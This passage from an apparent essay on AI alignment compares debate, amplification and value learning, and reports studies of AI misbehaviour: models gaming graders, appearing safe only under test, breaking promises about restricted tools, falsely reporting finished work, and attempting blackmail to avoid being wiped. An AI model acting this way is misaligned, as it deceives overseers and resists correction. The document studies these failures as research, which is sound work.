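Amplification has the same weakness. Suppose Hugh asks ten copies to each check one part of the range for a factor. They search for as long as they can, find nothing and honestly report that there is probably none. Hugh would get the same replies about a real prime, so Hugh's tree can't distinguish this number from a prime, although the quick test can. Imitation training doesn't reward splitting the question this way, so the error would be an accident. Under approval or reward, X gets a high score for any argument that H accepts, which gives it an incentive to look for such splits.

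Irving and colleagues had already noticed a similar problem with forecasts that involve chance. Alice might simulate the salmon run over fifty years and choose a bad outcome each year. No single year would look suspicious, but if each year has a 30% chance of being bad, fifty bad years in a row would almost never happen. Bob could point to the streak in this case, but Irving and colleagues doubted that every misleading simulation contains such an obvious sign.

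### Showing all the work

One reply is to allow only arguments that the players have enough computing power to work through completely. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) considers a long computation in which some steps need a human judgement. Checking a contract, for example, might include judging whether one clause says what the client meant. Alice carries out the whole computation, and Bob can repeat it. If they disagree about the result, they can compare their work at the halfway point, then halfway through the part where they differ, and so on until only one step is left for a person to judge.

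For a computation with fixed rules that takes T steps and S units of memory, the honest player's work grows as T log T and the judge's as S log T. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the computation is. A million-step computation takes about 20 rounds of halving. The honest player wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The paper also covers human judgements that vary at random and tasks in which the models propose their own solutions.

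Alice can no longer just assert that part of the range contains no factors. She has to show the work, and for a 600-digit number she would never finish. Bob can redo any argument she does finish and find any mistake in it.

The method requires the models to set out their reasoning so fully that a person with enough time could check all of it, and to be able to predict what people would say at each step. It doesn't help a model that has learned to recognise good transit plans but can't explain how. The 2025 paper calls this a significant sacrifice, because the appeal of the original debate was that players could go straight to the disputed point without writing out everything else.

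### Saying that something is wrong somewhere

The 2025 paper keeps the recursion but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into q subclaims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely they are to be true, including how their errors are correlated. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim, and at the end a person's judgement replaces Bob's estimate. If Alice is right about the direction of Bob's error, she gains in proportion to its size.

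In the example with the factors, Bob can say that each of the ten subclaims is 90% likely to be true but that exactly one is false, so he can be certain that Alice's main claim is wrong without knowing which subclaim is. Alice can't tell which one is false either. She will probably choose a true one, for which Bob's estimate is only ten percentage points too low, and earn very little. If she hides a flaw in the same way at the next level, his error shrinks to about one percentage point. Bob therefore no longer loses just because he can't locate the flaw, and Alice has to show that his doubts are misplaced.

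An honest Alice has a harder time, because Bob can cast a little doubt on every part of a correct argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require her argument to be stable. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

$$P(\text{the main conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\epsilon,$$

where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. In their example, two-thirds of studies find that a drug works. The majority disappears only if a quarter of those studies turn out to be flawed, which gives ρ = 4. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has ρ = 10, because one wrong subclaim in ten is enough to ruin it.

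With d levels, developers need on the order of $\rho^d$ training debates before they get a useful signal. For five levels, that is about 1,000 debates when ρ is 4 and 100,000 when ρ is 10. The larger figure equals the number of copies at the bottom of the dam tree, so debate would then save no work over checking every copy.

The main theorem has two parts. If Alice knows the answers to all her subclaims and has a stable argument, she can expect a reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ whatever Bob does. And for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who limits her average reward to

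$$\frac{P(\text{Alice is right})}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

where η is a small margin. This second part holds even if her arguments are unstable or obfuscated. If a true claim has no stable argument, the protocol rejects it, so it errs on the side of safety. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical proofs, in which every step matters, to a program that checks proofs.

This is the best answer so far to obfuscated arguments, but it has serious limits. Bob's size grows with $2^{3q}$, which exceeds a billion for ten subclaims. An argument that can survive several errors needs several independent supports, and each one makes Bob much larger. The proof shows that a good Bob exists by repeatedly correcting him with the true answers. Nobody has those answers in practice, so training would have to find him some other way. The guarantee also concerns average rewards over many questions,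 so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one. Three of the paper's authors found and fixed an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the theorem.

### Spot checks

Both debate protocols need two well-matched players. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that this requirement and the assumption that one player is honest may both be unrealistic. They show how a single model can prove its answer if the underlying computation is robust, meaning that the result stays the same when a small fraction of the human judgements are wrong. The verifier can then check a sample of the judgements. If the result survives errors in 1% of them, the most efficient version needs on the order of a hundred checks, even for a computation with a million judgements. No method of this kind works for every computation, because if one wrong judgement among a million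 could change the result, the verifier has to check them all.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, apply the idea to one person questioning one model. A model has written a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, picks one at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. The organiser rejects the schedule if any check fails, and accepts it once the passed checks provide enough evidence.

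Unlike most theories of debate, this one allows for mistakes by the person doing the checking. Suppose a schedule breaks one of its 20 requirements, and the organiser wants at most a 5% chance of accepting it. If she never makes a mistake, she needs 59 random checks, so checking all 20 once would be quicker. If she carries out each check correctly only 99% of the time, she needs 60. The theory then guarantees only a 55% chance that she accepts a good schedule, because each check is another opportunity to reject it by mistake. Random checks save effort only when a false claim must fail in many places. If a bad schedule always broke at least a tenth of its requirements, 29 perfect checks would be enough, however long the list.

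Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which a second model checked the answers. The answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models, but not for others.

Prover-estimator debate and single-model proofs both work best when an argument can survive a few errors. This is reassuring only if the errors are unrelated, and Bowkis and colleagues warn about linked errors. They also warn that some of the smallest questions will still need difficult judgements, such as how much an experiment on one model shows about whether another is secretly pursuing its own goals. Experts may disagree about this, and nobody has a simpler question to replace it with.

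### What the refuted hypothesis changes

In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. Many results in complexity theory had relied on it. The complexity-class results for HCH and debate and the guarantees for the two newer debate protocols did not, because their proofs describe strategies that work however hard 3-SAT is.

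Some of the surrounding claims do depend on other hardness assumptions. Debate helps a polynomial-time judge in theory only if PSPACE is larger than P, which almost every theorist believes but nobody has proved. EXP is provably larger than P, so the result for weak HCH doesn't need this assumption. The example of an obfuscated argument relies on the difficulty of factoring. Factoring algorithms that take less than exponential time have existed for decades, but they are still too slow for 600-digit numbers. Two of the four protocols from Chen and colleagues assume that a cheating model can't break certain cryptography in polynomial time. A faster 3-SAT algorithm that still took more than polynomial time wouldn't contradict this assumption.

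The refutation may matter more for future work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether Bob needs to be so large. Theorists often answer questions about minimum resources by assuming a stronger form of the refuted hypothesis, but the refutation also disproves the stronger form.

### Facts the judge has never learned

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, think this whole line of work concentrates on the wrong advantage by assuming that AI systems can carry out computations that people can't. Ordinary or quantum computers can probably simulate, without much loss of speed, any machine that physics allows, so even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of these problems. Its advantage is more likely to come from facts it has learned. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, seems to solve an extremely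 hard problem, probably because it has learned which cases occur in nature.

They are right about the hardest cases, but an AI can have a large advantage in computation without solving those. The 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem worked on equations that mathematicians had known for well over a century. They seem to have succeeded mainly by thinking more and faster.

For amplification and debate, it matters more that the models also have to learn what the judge accepts. Earlier theory mostly assumed that they already had this information. In the new model, two debaters face a series of questions and receive only the judge's verdicts, never the true answers. Debate then has much in common with value learning, because the debaters must infer a person's standards from limited evidence.

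Under these conditions, competition isn't always best. Lechner and colleagues construct a case in which competing debaters can be wrong on half of all questions, however long they continue, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. The cooperating debaters can use the judge's verdicts to learn instead of trying to win each round. The case is artificial, and cooperation would be risky if the debaters shared a hidden aim.

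A judge's mistakes do more damage in debate than a teacher's mistakes do in ordinary learning. In the standard theory of learning from a stream of examples, a learner whose teacher is wrong 5% of the time can eventually reduce its own error rate to about 5%. Learning through debate has no such guarantee. If the debaters would make d mistakes with a perfect judge, then k wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to d times k. On a hard subject, where d is large, even a judge who is nearly always right could train a model that is often wrong.

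## Whether training produces the tree or something else

Like the debaters that Lechner and colleagues studied, a model trained by amplification has to learn what people mean to teach it. Even if HCH would give good answers and catch its own mistakes, people would be using the trained model, X, and X's training checks only that its answers match the group's on a limited set of questions. Hubinger points out that imitation produces HCH itself only with unlimited data, model capacity and training time. The safety of any real system therefore depends on what X is like when all three are limited.

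### A program that does something extra

Yudkowsky's critique on MIRI's website illustrates the danger with the example of a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. A developer can run the program on thousands of scrambled cubes, count its moves and reward a low count. But the program might also switch the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that sends mobile phone signals. It would get the same score, and the developer wouldn't find the signals without knowing what to look for.

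Yudkowsky calls this the X-and-only-X problem, where X is the property people want. Checking that an output has X is much easier than checking that nothing also shaped the output for another purpose. Christiano described the cause slightly differently, saying that training selects only for X but can produce a system that pursues something else, whose outputs then serve both ends.

Exact imitation would avoid the problem. If Hugh would never hide a transmitter in a puzzle solver, an exact copy of Hugh wouldn't either, and nobody would need to inspect the program. Yudkowsky gave this as his reason for staying excited about Christiano's work. He was willing to give "the keys to the universe" to a few people, including Christiano, because he expected them to hand the keys back.

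### How close is close enough

Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could build an exact imitator of a person safely, because imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. A program that beats Shusaku, a nineteenth-century master of Go, is easier to build than one whose play a scholar can't distinguish from his. A person is far more intelligent than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. By the same reasoning, an exact imitator of Hugh would need all of Hugh's abilities as well as its own. Before they could begin, developers would have to build something probably smarter than any human, with no safe way to do so.

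An approximate copy is easier, but then the guarantee depends on how the copy differs from the original. Yudkowsky considered three cases:

- The copy behaves exactly like Christiano with five fewer IQ points. If this is the only difference, the guarantee is still good.
- The copy's outputs are close to the person's on some numerical measure. The guarantee disappears quickly, because a clever adversary can do a lot with small changes.
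- People can't tell the copy from a human. This gives no protection against anything that people can't detect, such as the phone signals.

Ordinary imitation training reduces a numerical measure of the distance between a model's output and a person's, so it offers the weak kind of closeness. Language models can now write convincingly like people, but Yudkowsky said that meeting this standard guarantees nothing. Amplification also requires imitating groups made up of imitations, and the people's good qualities would have to survive both steps.

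His arithmetic shows why average closeness is so weak. Suppose the full tree sends a quadrillion messages, and an untrustworthy predictor could usefully tamper with a billion of them. It gives the tampered version a one-in-a-million chance each time, so about 1,000 tampered messages appear in a full run. To do this, it lowers the probability of the honest message by only one part in a million. After n comparisons with a real person, its standing relative to an honest predictor has fallen to

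$$\left(1 - 10^{-6}\right)^{n} \approx e^{-n/1{,}000{,}000}.$$

The odds against it reach 1,000 to one after about seven million comparisons. Each comparison takes a person a day, so this is about 19,000 years of work. Yudkowsky was criticising Christiano's idea of training a million varied predictors and throwing out those that disagreed with reality. Christiano thought better mathematics could reduce the comparisons to a small fixed number per bad predictor. But he had become pessimistic about the idea for other reasons, partly because a million predictors might not be enough.

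### Informed oversight and the worst case

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would solve the X-and-only-X problem, but he considered it implausible and said his approach didn't rely on it. He accepted copies that "mess up all over the place", as long as none of their mistakes came from searching for something harmful. By this standard, a copy of Hugh that can't do long division is acceptable, but one that hides transmitters is not. Christiano proposed two safeguards against the harmful kind of copy.

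Under informed oversight, a smarter overseer judges each action with some information about how the weaker model chose it. For example, the acting model could share its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, with a second model that explains the action. The explanation could reveal that the model's reasoning had involved radio signals, so the overseer of the Rubik's Cube program wouldn't have to find the transmitter by reading the code. The overseer, H with several copies of X, would need much of the universality that Christiano later tried to define.

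An overseer can judge only the actions a model takes, so Christiano also wanted to train for the worst case. A model that does something terrible on one question in a million will pass a test of 1,000 random questions 99.9% of the time. Testers would need about three million questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Random testing may never reveal a failure with a specific trigger, such as a sign that nobody is watching. Christiano instead proposed searching deliberately for situations in which the model behaves badly, proving that there are none, or understanding the model's internals well enough to see why there are none.

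He called both safeguards hard problems but saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic about either. He told Yudkowsky, however, that proof that either was impossible would largely convince him that he was doomed. *Prize for probable problems* lists both possibilities among the obstacles that might make his approach fail, along with errors that amplification itself magnifies.

### One mistake in a thousand

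The dam tree contains 111,111 answers. Suppose each has a 0.1% chance of being badly wrong, independently of the others. The tree then contains about 111 bad answers on average, and the chance of none at all is

$$0.999^{111{,}111} \approx 5 \times 10^{-49}.$$

The obvious remedy is to put each question to several copies and take the majority answer. If $p$ is the chance that one copy fails, a majority of three fails with probability $3p^2(1-p) + p^3$, or roughly $3p^2$. A majority of five fails with probability roughly $10p^3$.

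| Copies per question | Chance of a bad majority | Expected bad answers in the tree | Chance of a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 111 | practically zero |
| 3 | 0.0003% | 0.33 | 72% |
| 5 | 0.000001% | 0.001 | 99.9% |

Reliability amplification is Christiano's term for the general task of combining copies that sometimes fail into a group that fails less often. It complements splitting questions, which adds ability but also creates more opportunities for error. MAKER relied on the same effect to make a million correct moves.

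The table assumes that the copies fail independently. But copies of one model have the same weights, so a question that misleads one will usually mislead the others, as with copies of Hugh. If a tenth of the failures are shared, about 11 bad answers remain however many copies vote, and the chance of a run with no bad answers is about one in 67,000. Expected failures can fall to the 0.001 that five votes seemed to offer only if no more than one failure in 100,000 is shared.

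X doesn't run the tree when it answers, but a similar sum applies to its training. Let $\epsilon_n$ be the chance that X gives a bad answer after n rounds, and let δ be the new error that each distillation adds. If the group asks ten subquestions and one bad reply spoils the result, then roughly

$$\epsilon_{n+1} = 10\,\epsilon_n + \delta.$$

Starting from δ, five rounds bring the error to 111,111δ, with the size of the dam tree as the multiplier. (The formula stops making sense once the error nears 100%, which at δ = 0.1% happens within three rounds.) If three copies vote on every subquestion, and a share c of their errors is common to all three, the rule becomes approximately

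$$\epsilon_{n+1} = 10\,c\,\epsilon_n + 30\,\epsilon_n^2 + \delta.$$

With no shared errors and δ at 0.1%, the error rate settles at 0.103%. With half of the errors shared, it grows about fivefold each round. Voting can't stop the growth when more than one in ten errors is shared.

These formulas are too pessimistic about many questions. One wrong salmon count out of ten barely affects the advice on the dam, and H can reject an odd-looking reply in every round. But H catches the obvious mistakes, so the ones that pass into the next round tend to be ones that H and the copies all miss.

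### A random walk in the space of minds

Armstrong, in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, objected to the claim that each round "preserves alignment", though he expected distillation itself to add only small errors. A spam filter acts in people's interests as long as it can't send messages, and a robot that moves boxes may be safe only as long as it can't plan more than 16 moves ahead. Each round of amplification gives the agent harder tasks and more options. Developers might show that the new agent is as safe as the old one on the old tasks, but they need to know whether it is safe on the new ones.

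Armstrong also described how selection could corrupt the process even if no copy starts with bad intentions. Suppose H asks several copies for a plan and stops them all as soon as one offers something H likes. Distillation then trains the next model to produce acceptable plans as fast as possible. Armstrong expected that a few more rounds of this would produce models "extremely adept at manipulating H". If H watches for corrupted helpers, the process selects for helpers that look honest, and a corrupted helper may look perfect more easily than an honest one. The copies don't need to conspire, because some ability to sway H and a common bias, a harmful form of the shared error in the voting example, are enough.

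Pure imitation doesn't remove this pressure, since X learns to reproduce whatever the group returned, including the plan that H happened to like. Armstrong conceded that each of his examples would be easy to patch, but he worried about the ones nobody had thought of. He wrote that without a definition of a good final system, the rounds are "taking a random walk in the space of minds".

A commenter replied that Christiano wants X to learn corrigibility, which may tolerate errors better than learning values does. A system with slightly wrong values has a reason to resist correction, but one that is slightly bad at helping would still help people fix it. Errors would then shrink between rounds, and the system would keep returning to roughly the intended behavior. The commenter warned that this advantage might not be real. Langlois expected the loss of alignment to grow with the gain in ability.

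Some evidence suggests that flaws can survive retraining. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four controlled environments in which language models learned shortcuts, such as appearing safe only in situations that resembled tests. In some cases, the ordinary performance score held steady or improved while the hidden shortcut became more common. Some shortcuts also spread through further training or became harder to remove. These experiments did not involve amplification, but they give reason to doubt that each round will remove the faults of the previous one.

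### Inspecting the model

Inner alignment would fail if X had some other goal and gave the group's answers only because doing so was the best way to achieve that goal during training. This is the same as the Rubik's Cube problem, except that the hidden extra is in the model itself rather than in the program it writes.

Between Hubinger's regular inspections, which he calls intermittent oversight, X may become deceptive and then have a chance to disguise its reasoning before the next one. And if training naturally produces models too opaque for the overseer to clear, a careful team will never have a model to release.

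Making the overseer's estimate of danger part of the training signal, which Hubinger calls relaxed adversarial training, can steer X away from deception before it starts. But X may learn only to pass inspection. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in present-day training, where developers use automated monitors to penalise cheating. A monitor that works early in training may miss the cheating that remains later.

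They instead let the model learn from the cheating that a monitor detects, but confine that learning to a separate set of parameters, which they delete afterwards. In their experiments, this also prevented some cheating that the monitor couldn't detect. The idea is encouraging, but they tested it only with small models and simple monitors, so it is not an established remedy for a deceptive X.

Hubinger mentions that checking for myopia instead has a practical benefit, because a model that cares about the consequences of its answers might give simpler and less useful ones to make the reader easier to predict. The overseer still needs tools to distinguish a myopic model from one that only acts myopic. And a myopic copy of somebody who plans ahead will still write plans, so myopia can't protect people from the aims of HCH itself.

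### What reinforcement learning instils

Researchers can now test whether a trained model follows the standard its developers intended or only the judgement of whatever scores it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

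A reward-seeking model and a well-meaning one behave alike whenever the grader rewards the right thing, so the researchers made the two come apart. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and the users preferred the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. If f is one of the styles, G the grader and D the other party, the measure is

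$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}_f(G \text{ wants } f,\ D \text{ doesn't}) - \text{rate}_f(D \text{ wants } f,\ G \text{ doesn't}).$$

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers trained these beliefs into the model because a model may treat a preference stated in its prompt as a test.

They applied the method to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. Over 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on. Comparisons that left the grader out changed little. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time if its documents had described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 24% of the time if they had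 described one that rewards honesty. For a late version the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78.

The method also gave sensible results on models whose aims the researchers knew. According to the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The results apply mainly to coding tasks, and the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. In December, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on the open model Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and didn't find the effect, so reinforcement learning evidently doesn't always produce it.

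Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more or less common. It predicts that more varied training, for the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work everywhere, such as reward-seeking. An earlier mathematical toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis.

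In a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a habit that suits one environment starts out 1,000 times as strong as the general habit of working out what the grader rewards. Both score equally well, and each round in which a habit is useful makes it 1% stronger. After 1,000 rounds in a single environment, both have grown about 21,000-fold, so the narrow habit is still 1,000 times as strong. But if the 1,000 rounds are split evenly across ten environments, each with its own narrow habit, each narrow habit grows only 2.7-fold in its 100 rounds. The general habit is useful in all 1,000 rounds and ends up nearly eight times as strong as any of them. In a December lecture, *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (2026), Nathan Lambert puts the number of environments in current training at about a million.

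For amplification, these findings matter most to the approval-based form and to recursive reward modelling, because in both X learns by reinforcement and H grades it with help from copies of X. A reward-seeking X would give H what it expects H to approve, and the copies helping H judge would have learned to do the same. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* likens the output of systems that become skilled at making things look good to a Potemkin village, and H might end up approving output of this kind.

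Imitative amplification is the only form of amplification without a grader, since X learns by predicting the group's answers. Reinforcement learning can still affect it in two ways. Developers would probably start from a model that has already had a lot of reinforcement learning, and relaxed adversarial training, Hubinger's remedy for inner misalignment, introduces a grader by adding an overseer's score to the imitation target.

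Reinforcement learning can also teach good habits. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues used it to train models on realistic situations that call for truthfulness, fairness, awareness of risk and corrigibility. OpenAI reported that the gains extended beyond the subjects used in training and held up under adversarial pressure. These results are encouraging for the approval-based methods, but they don't answer the objection from Højmark and colleagues, who point out that a reward-seeking model would also do well on alignment tests, and that training against its bad behaviour may change only its beliefs about what the grader wants.

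### What a competitor saves

A rival who skips all this has much less work to do. If H asks ten subquestions and three copies answer each, every training example takes 30 calls to X before X can learn from it. The careful team also needs inspections and H's time, and some of its models fail the checks. Yudkowsky thought it extremely plausible that the added difficulties of alignment would together delay a careful team by two years. He might have accepted a twentyfold slowdown, but Christiano thought even a tenfold one was "almost totally doomed".

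How much amplification adds to the total computation depends on the share of training it applies to. When fine-tuning was a small addition to a model's main training, using ten times as much computation for it would have had little effect on the total. Lambert says that reinforcement learning now generally uses more computation than the initial training on text. One recent model, Beam, had just under four weeks of initial training on 6,144 chips and then four weeks of reinforcement learning on 10,500, or about 1.7 times as much chip time. If amplification doubled the computation used for reinforcement learning, as it roughly did per question in the 2018 experiments, the total would rise by about 60%. If it multiplied that computation by ten, the total would be nearly seven times as high.

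The rival saves most by skipping amplification on code and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and amplification adds least. For a transit plan, the rival would have to rely on unaided raters and would get a worse training signal. It is unclear whether customers would notice the difference soon enough.

Developers already run part of the loop. Lambert describes a common recipe that trains specialist models by reinforcement learning and then distils them into a single model. The teachers are models that learned to score well, and no person leads them as H leads the group.

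One commenter on Christiano's prize feared that amplification could make matters worse if nobody ever proved that it stays safe over many rounds. Policymakers might hesitate to deploy an obviously dangerous system, but they would be much more tempted by one that looks safe, especially in a war or under economic pressure, and the remaining problems would be easy to dismiss as esoteric.

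## Which approach promises more, and how success would be recognised

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth compares the approaches by what each would produce if it worked about as well as anyone could realistically hope. He doesn't think amplification would offer the safest system available, which might have persuaded a careful team to accept its extra demands. He argues that HCH methods "at best mimic a human with a massive hierarchical bureaucracy", so the result can't be better aligned than that person and bureaucracy would be. Inverse reinforcement learning at best finds a numerical score that approximates human values, whereas a system that has learned human values correctly and acts on them pursues the values themselves.

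In the dam example, a perfect tree gives the advice that Hugh would give with a staff of more than 100,000 copies of himself. If Hugh tends to forget the families who fish downstream, his copies will too. A system that had learned Hugh's values could consider the families, because Hugh cares about them even if his decisions seldom show it.

This ceiling may matter less than it seems to. A person with an enormous staff can have them study what people value and then build a system that learns those values. Udell's docile research assistant had a similar job, helping people design a better successor. HCH could then be a stage on the way to Wentworth's best case, as long as a flawed system can build one better than itself.

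### Errors that pass to successors

Wentworth's second argument gives a reason to doubt that it can. He sees two ways to keep AI aligned over the long run. People could find a method reliable enough to keep using as AI advances, or they could align one system of roughly human ability and have it find better methods. His own plan relies on the second, since he doesn't expect alignment that happens by default to be reliable or to survive large gains in ability. He calls this scary, because people would be trusting an AI to align its successors with no sure way to know whether it was itself aligned.

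He thought that the first system's aims would matter a great deal. A system that tries to look as if it is doing what people want will design a successor that is even better at looking that way, whereas a system with a basically correct model of human values has no reason to do this. Wentworth concludes that if the growth of such errors turns out to be a major limit on long-term alignment, learning values is plausibly more likely to work than HCH or inverse reinforcement learning.

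The arithmetic is the same as for amplification's rounds. If each generation keeps 99% of its parent's alignment, about 60% is left after fifty generations. To keep 99% after fifty, each generation would have to keep 99.98%.

This calculation assumes that alignment is a single quantity, that it shrinks by the same proportion each time, and that nobody restores it. Values might erode unevenly. A system that cared slightly less about everything people care about could still be good to live with, but one that had lost only its respect for consent could be a disaster.

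The sum also leaves out fresh mistakes. Wentworth conceded that even a well-aligned AI might make some when it designs its successor. Let $e_n$ be the share of people's values that generation n gets wrong, g the factor by which each generation magnifies the errors it inherits, and δ the new error that it adds. Then

$$e_{n+1} = g\,e_n + \delta,$$

which has the same form as the rule for errors in amplification's training rounds. With invented numbers, it gives these results:

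| Error at the start | g | New error per generation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 | none | everything wrong by generation 49 |
| none | 1.1 | 0.1% | everything wrong by generation 49 |
| 20% | 0.9 | 0.1% | 1.1% wrong after 50 generations |

Starting with a perfect system gains almost nothing if later generations magnify whatever goes wrong. If each generation instead repairs a tenth of the faults it inherits, even a poor first system does little lasting harm. Wentworth's argument therefore requires a line of systems that notice and repair their own faults, not just a correct first system. This may be easier for corrigible systems than for ones that act on slightly wrong values.

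AI systems' ability to repair one another's faults seems to depend on whether anyone can measure those faults. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI researchers built on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known problems in other models, including deception and flattery, all of which have public benchmarks. The best methods also helped on a benchmark withheld from the AI researchers, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced people, given up to eight hours each, did worse than the AI researchers.

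No benchmark shows whether the next model is secretly pursuing its own goals. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI researchers to make mistakes on such questions that are harder to catch than human mistakes. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the others. AI researchers will also make some mistakes that no person would. For example, one might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal its purpose to the model under test. Current models misreport their work on difficult tasks. GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing an impossible coding task in 29% of samples, and Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on such tasks 45% of the time.

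In most sciences, later experiments expose errors like these. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible aether until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. But if a safety verdict is too optimistic, developers may release a dangerous system before anyone discovers the mistake.

### Best cases and likely cases

Kosoy's complaint that Wentworth had looked harder for flaws in other methods than in his own applies most directly to this comparison. She thought a person with a bureaucracy might or might not be aligned, depending on how people organise it, and didn't accept that a bureaucracy sets a fixed limit on alignment. The experiments with teams of Claude models support her view, since a safety lead and a written specification removed most of the gap between teams and single agents.

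She also argued that this kind of failure could affect Wentworth's route. If groups can pursue things that none of their members want, a model that learns from human behaviour will learn about those pursuits too. Kosoy called these "Molochian" values, after Moloch, a common name in this debate for destructive competition that nobody chose. Suppose every fisherman on a river wants the salmon to last, but each catches as many as he can because the others do. A model trained on fifty years of data from the river would learn an accurate concept of what the fishing community works towards, which might be a river without salmon. If the labels came mostly from the community's decisions, they could easily pick out that concept instead of what the fishermen want.

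Wentworth answered that the passage she objected to compared only best cases. He said that his own route has comparable weaknesses and that much of the essay discusses them.

That is a fair reading of the essay, but it means the comparison doesn't show which approach to pursue. Suppose a system with correctly learned values is worth 100 and a good HCH tree only 80. If the first has a 10% chance of success and the second 20%, their expected values are 10 and 16. The 10% is Wentworth's estimate for his own route. He gave none for HCH, and the other numbers are invented.

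Given these odds, both approaches will probably fail, so how each one fails matters more than the difference between their best cases. If amplification fails because a problem can't be broken into parts, people get a useless answer, whereas if value learning fails, they may get a capable system that pursues something slightly different from what they want. This favours amplification, but the advantage is smaller because amplification can also fail by producing a deceptive X.

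### Asking when in doubt

Kosoy's case for amplification rests on the system's ability to ask H when its hypotheses predict different answers. In a simple version, the system has 1,000 hypotheses about how H answers questions. Each predicts one definite answer to every question, and one of the hypotheses is right. The system answers by itself when all the remaining hypotheses predict the same answer. Otherwise it asks H and discards every hypothesis that was wrong. Each question to H removes at least one hypothesis, so the system needs to ask at most 999.

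A hostile hypothesis cannot change an answer under this rule. To do so, it would have to predict something other than what H would say. The correct hypothesis would then disagree with it, so the question would go to H, and H's answer would eliminate the hostile hypothesis.

The same rule fails for values, because Hugh's replies can't rule out that he is only playing a part. The system might also gain from changing the evidence. If it learns what Hugh wants from his reaction to a fish counter, it can get the same happy reaction by tampering with the counter.

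Amplification's advantage is smaller in practice than in this example. Neural networks don't hold a tidy list of hypotheses, and the hypotheses they represent may not include the correct one. The rule also needs someone who can answer the question. When a question is too hard for H alone, the system has to ask H and several copies of X, and they may confirm the wrong answer if every copy has the same fault.

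### What has to be true

For amplification to work, hard problems must divide into pieces that people can judge, and the group working on them must stay well-meaning as it grows and catch its own mistakes. Training must then produce a model that behaves like the group, and all of this must hold in every round. Value learning requires less. The model must have a usable concept of what people value, training must pick out that concept rather than the raters' approval, and the system must act on it.

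The shorter list of requirements isn't necessarily easier to meet. Researchers can test several of amplification's requirements separately, on problems with known answers. In one such test, a model did worse when it divided mathematics problems for itself and better once people told it how to divide them. Nobody has a set of known answers about human values, so researchers testing whether a model had the right concept of them would have to rely on people's judgements, which the concept is supposed to improve on.

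Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar divide in today's terms. To train AI on tasks that people judge badly, developers can rely on generalisation, which means training it on easier tasks and trusting that the skill will carry over, or on scalable oversight, which means improving the judging by splitting the task up. A developer relying on generalisation might train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope that it learns to design new ones. But if those tests don't measure honesty, the model may learn only what they reward. Value learning needs generalisation to work on questions of right and wrong, and amplification is a form of scalable oversight.

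### How far trained values carry

Current models provide some evidence about the first of these. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes did seriously harmful things in invented dilemmas. In one test, a model handled a company's email, which revealed that an executive called Kyle was about to wipe the model and was having an affair. Some models tried to blackmail him.

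Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for training that would stop this and also carry over to other situations. They think the main cause was a gap in the safety training of the Claude 4 models, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations without tools. When placed in a story about an AI under threat, the model apparently fell back on what it had learned about such stories from human writing. It behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

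Training a model on about 10,000 dilemmas much like those in the tests, in which the AI always refused to do the harmful thing, reduced its rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this material.

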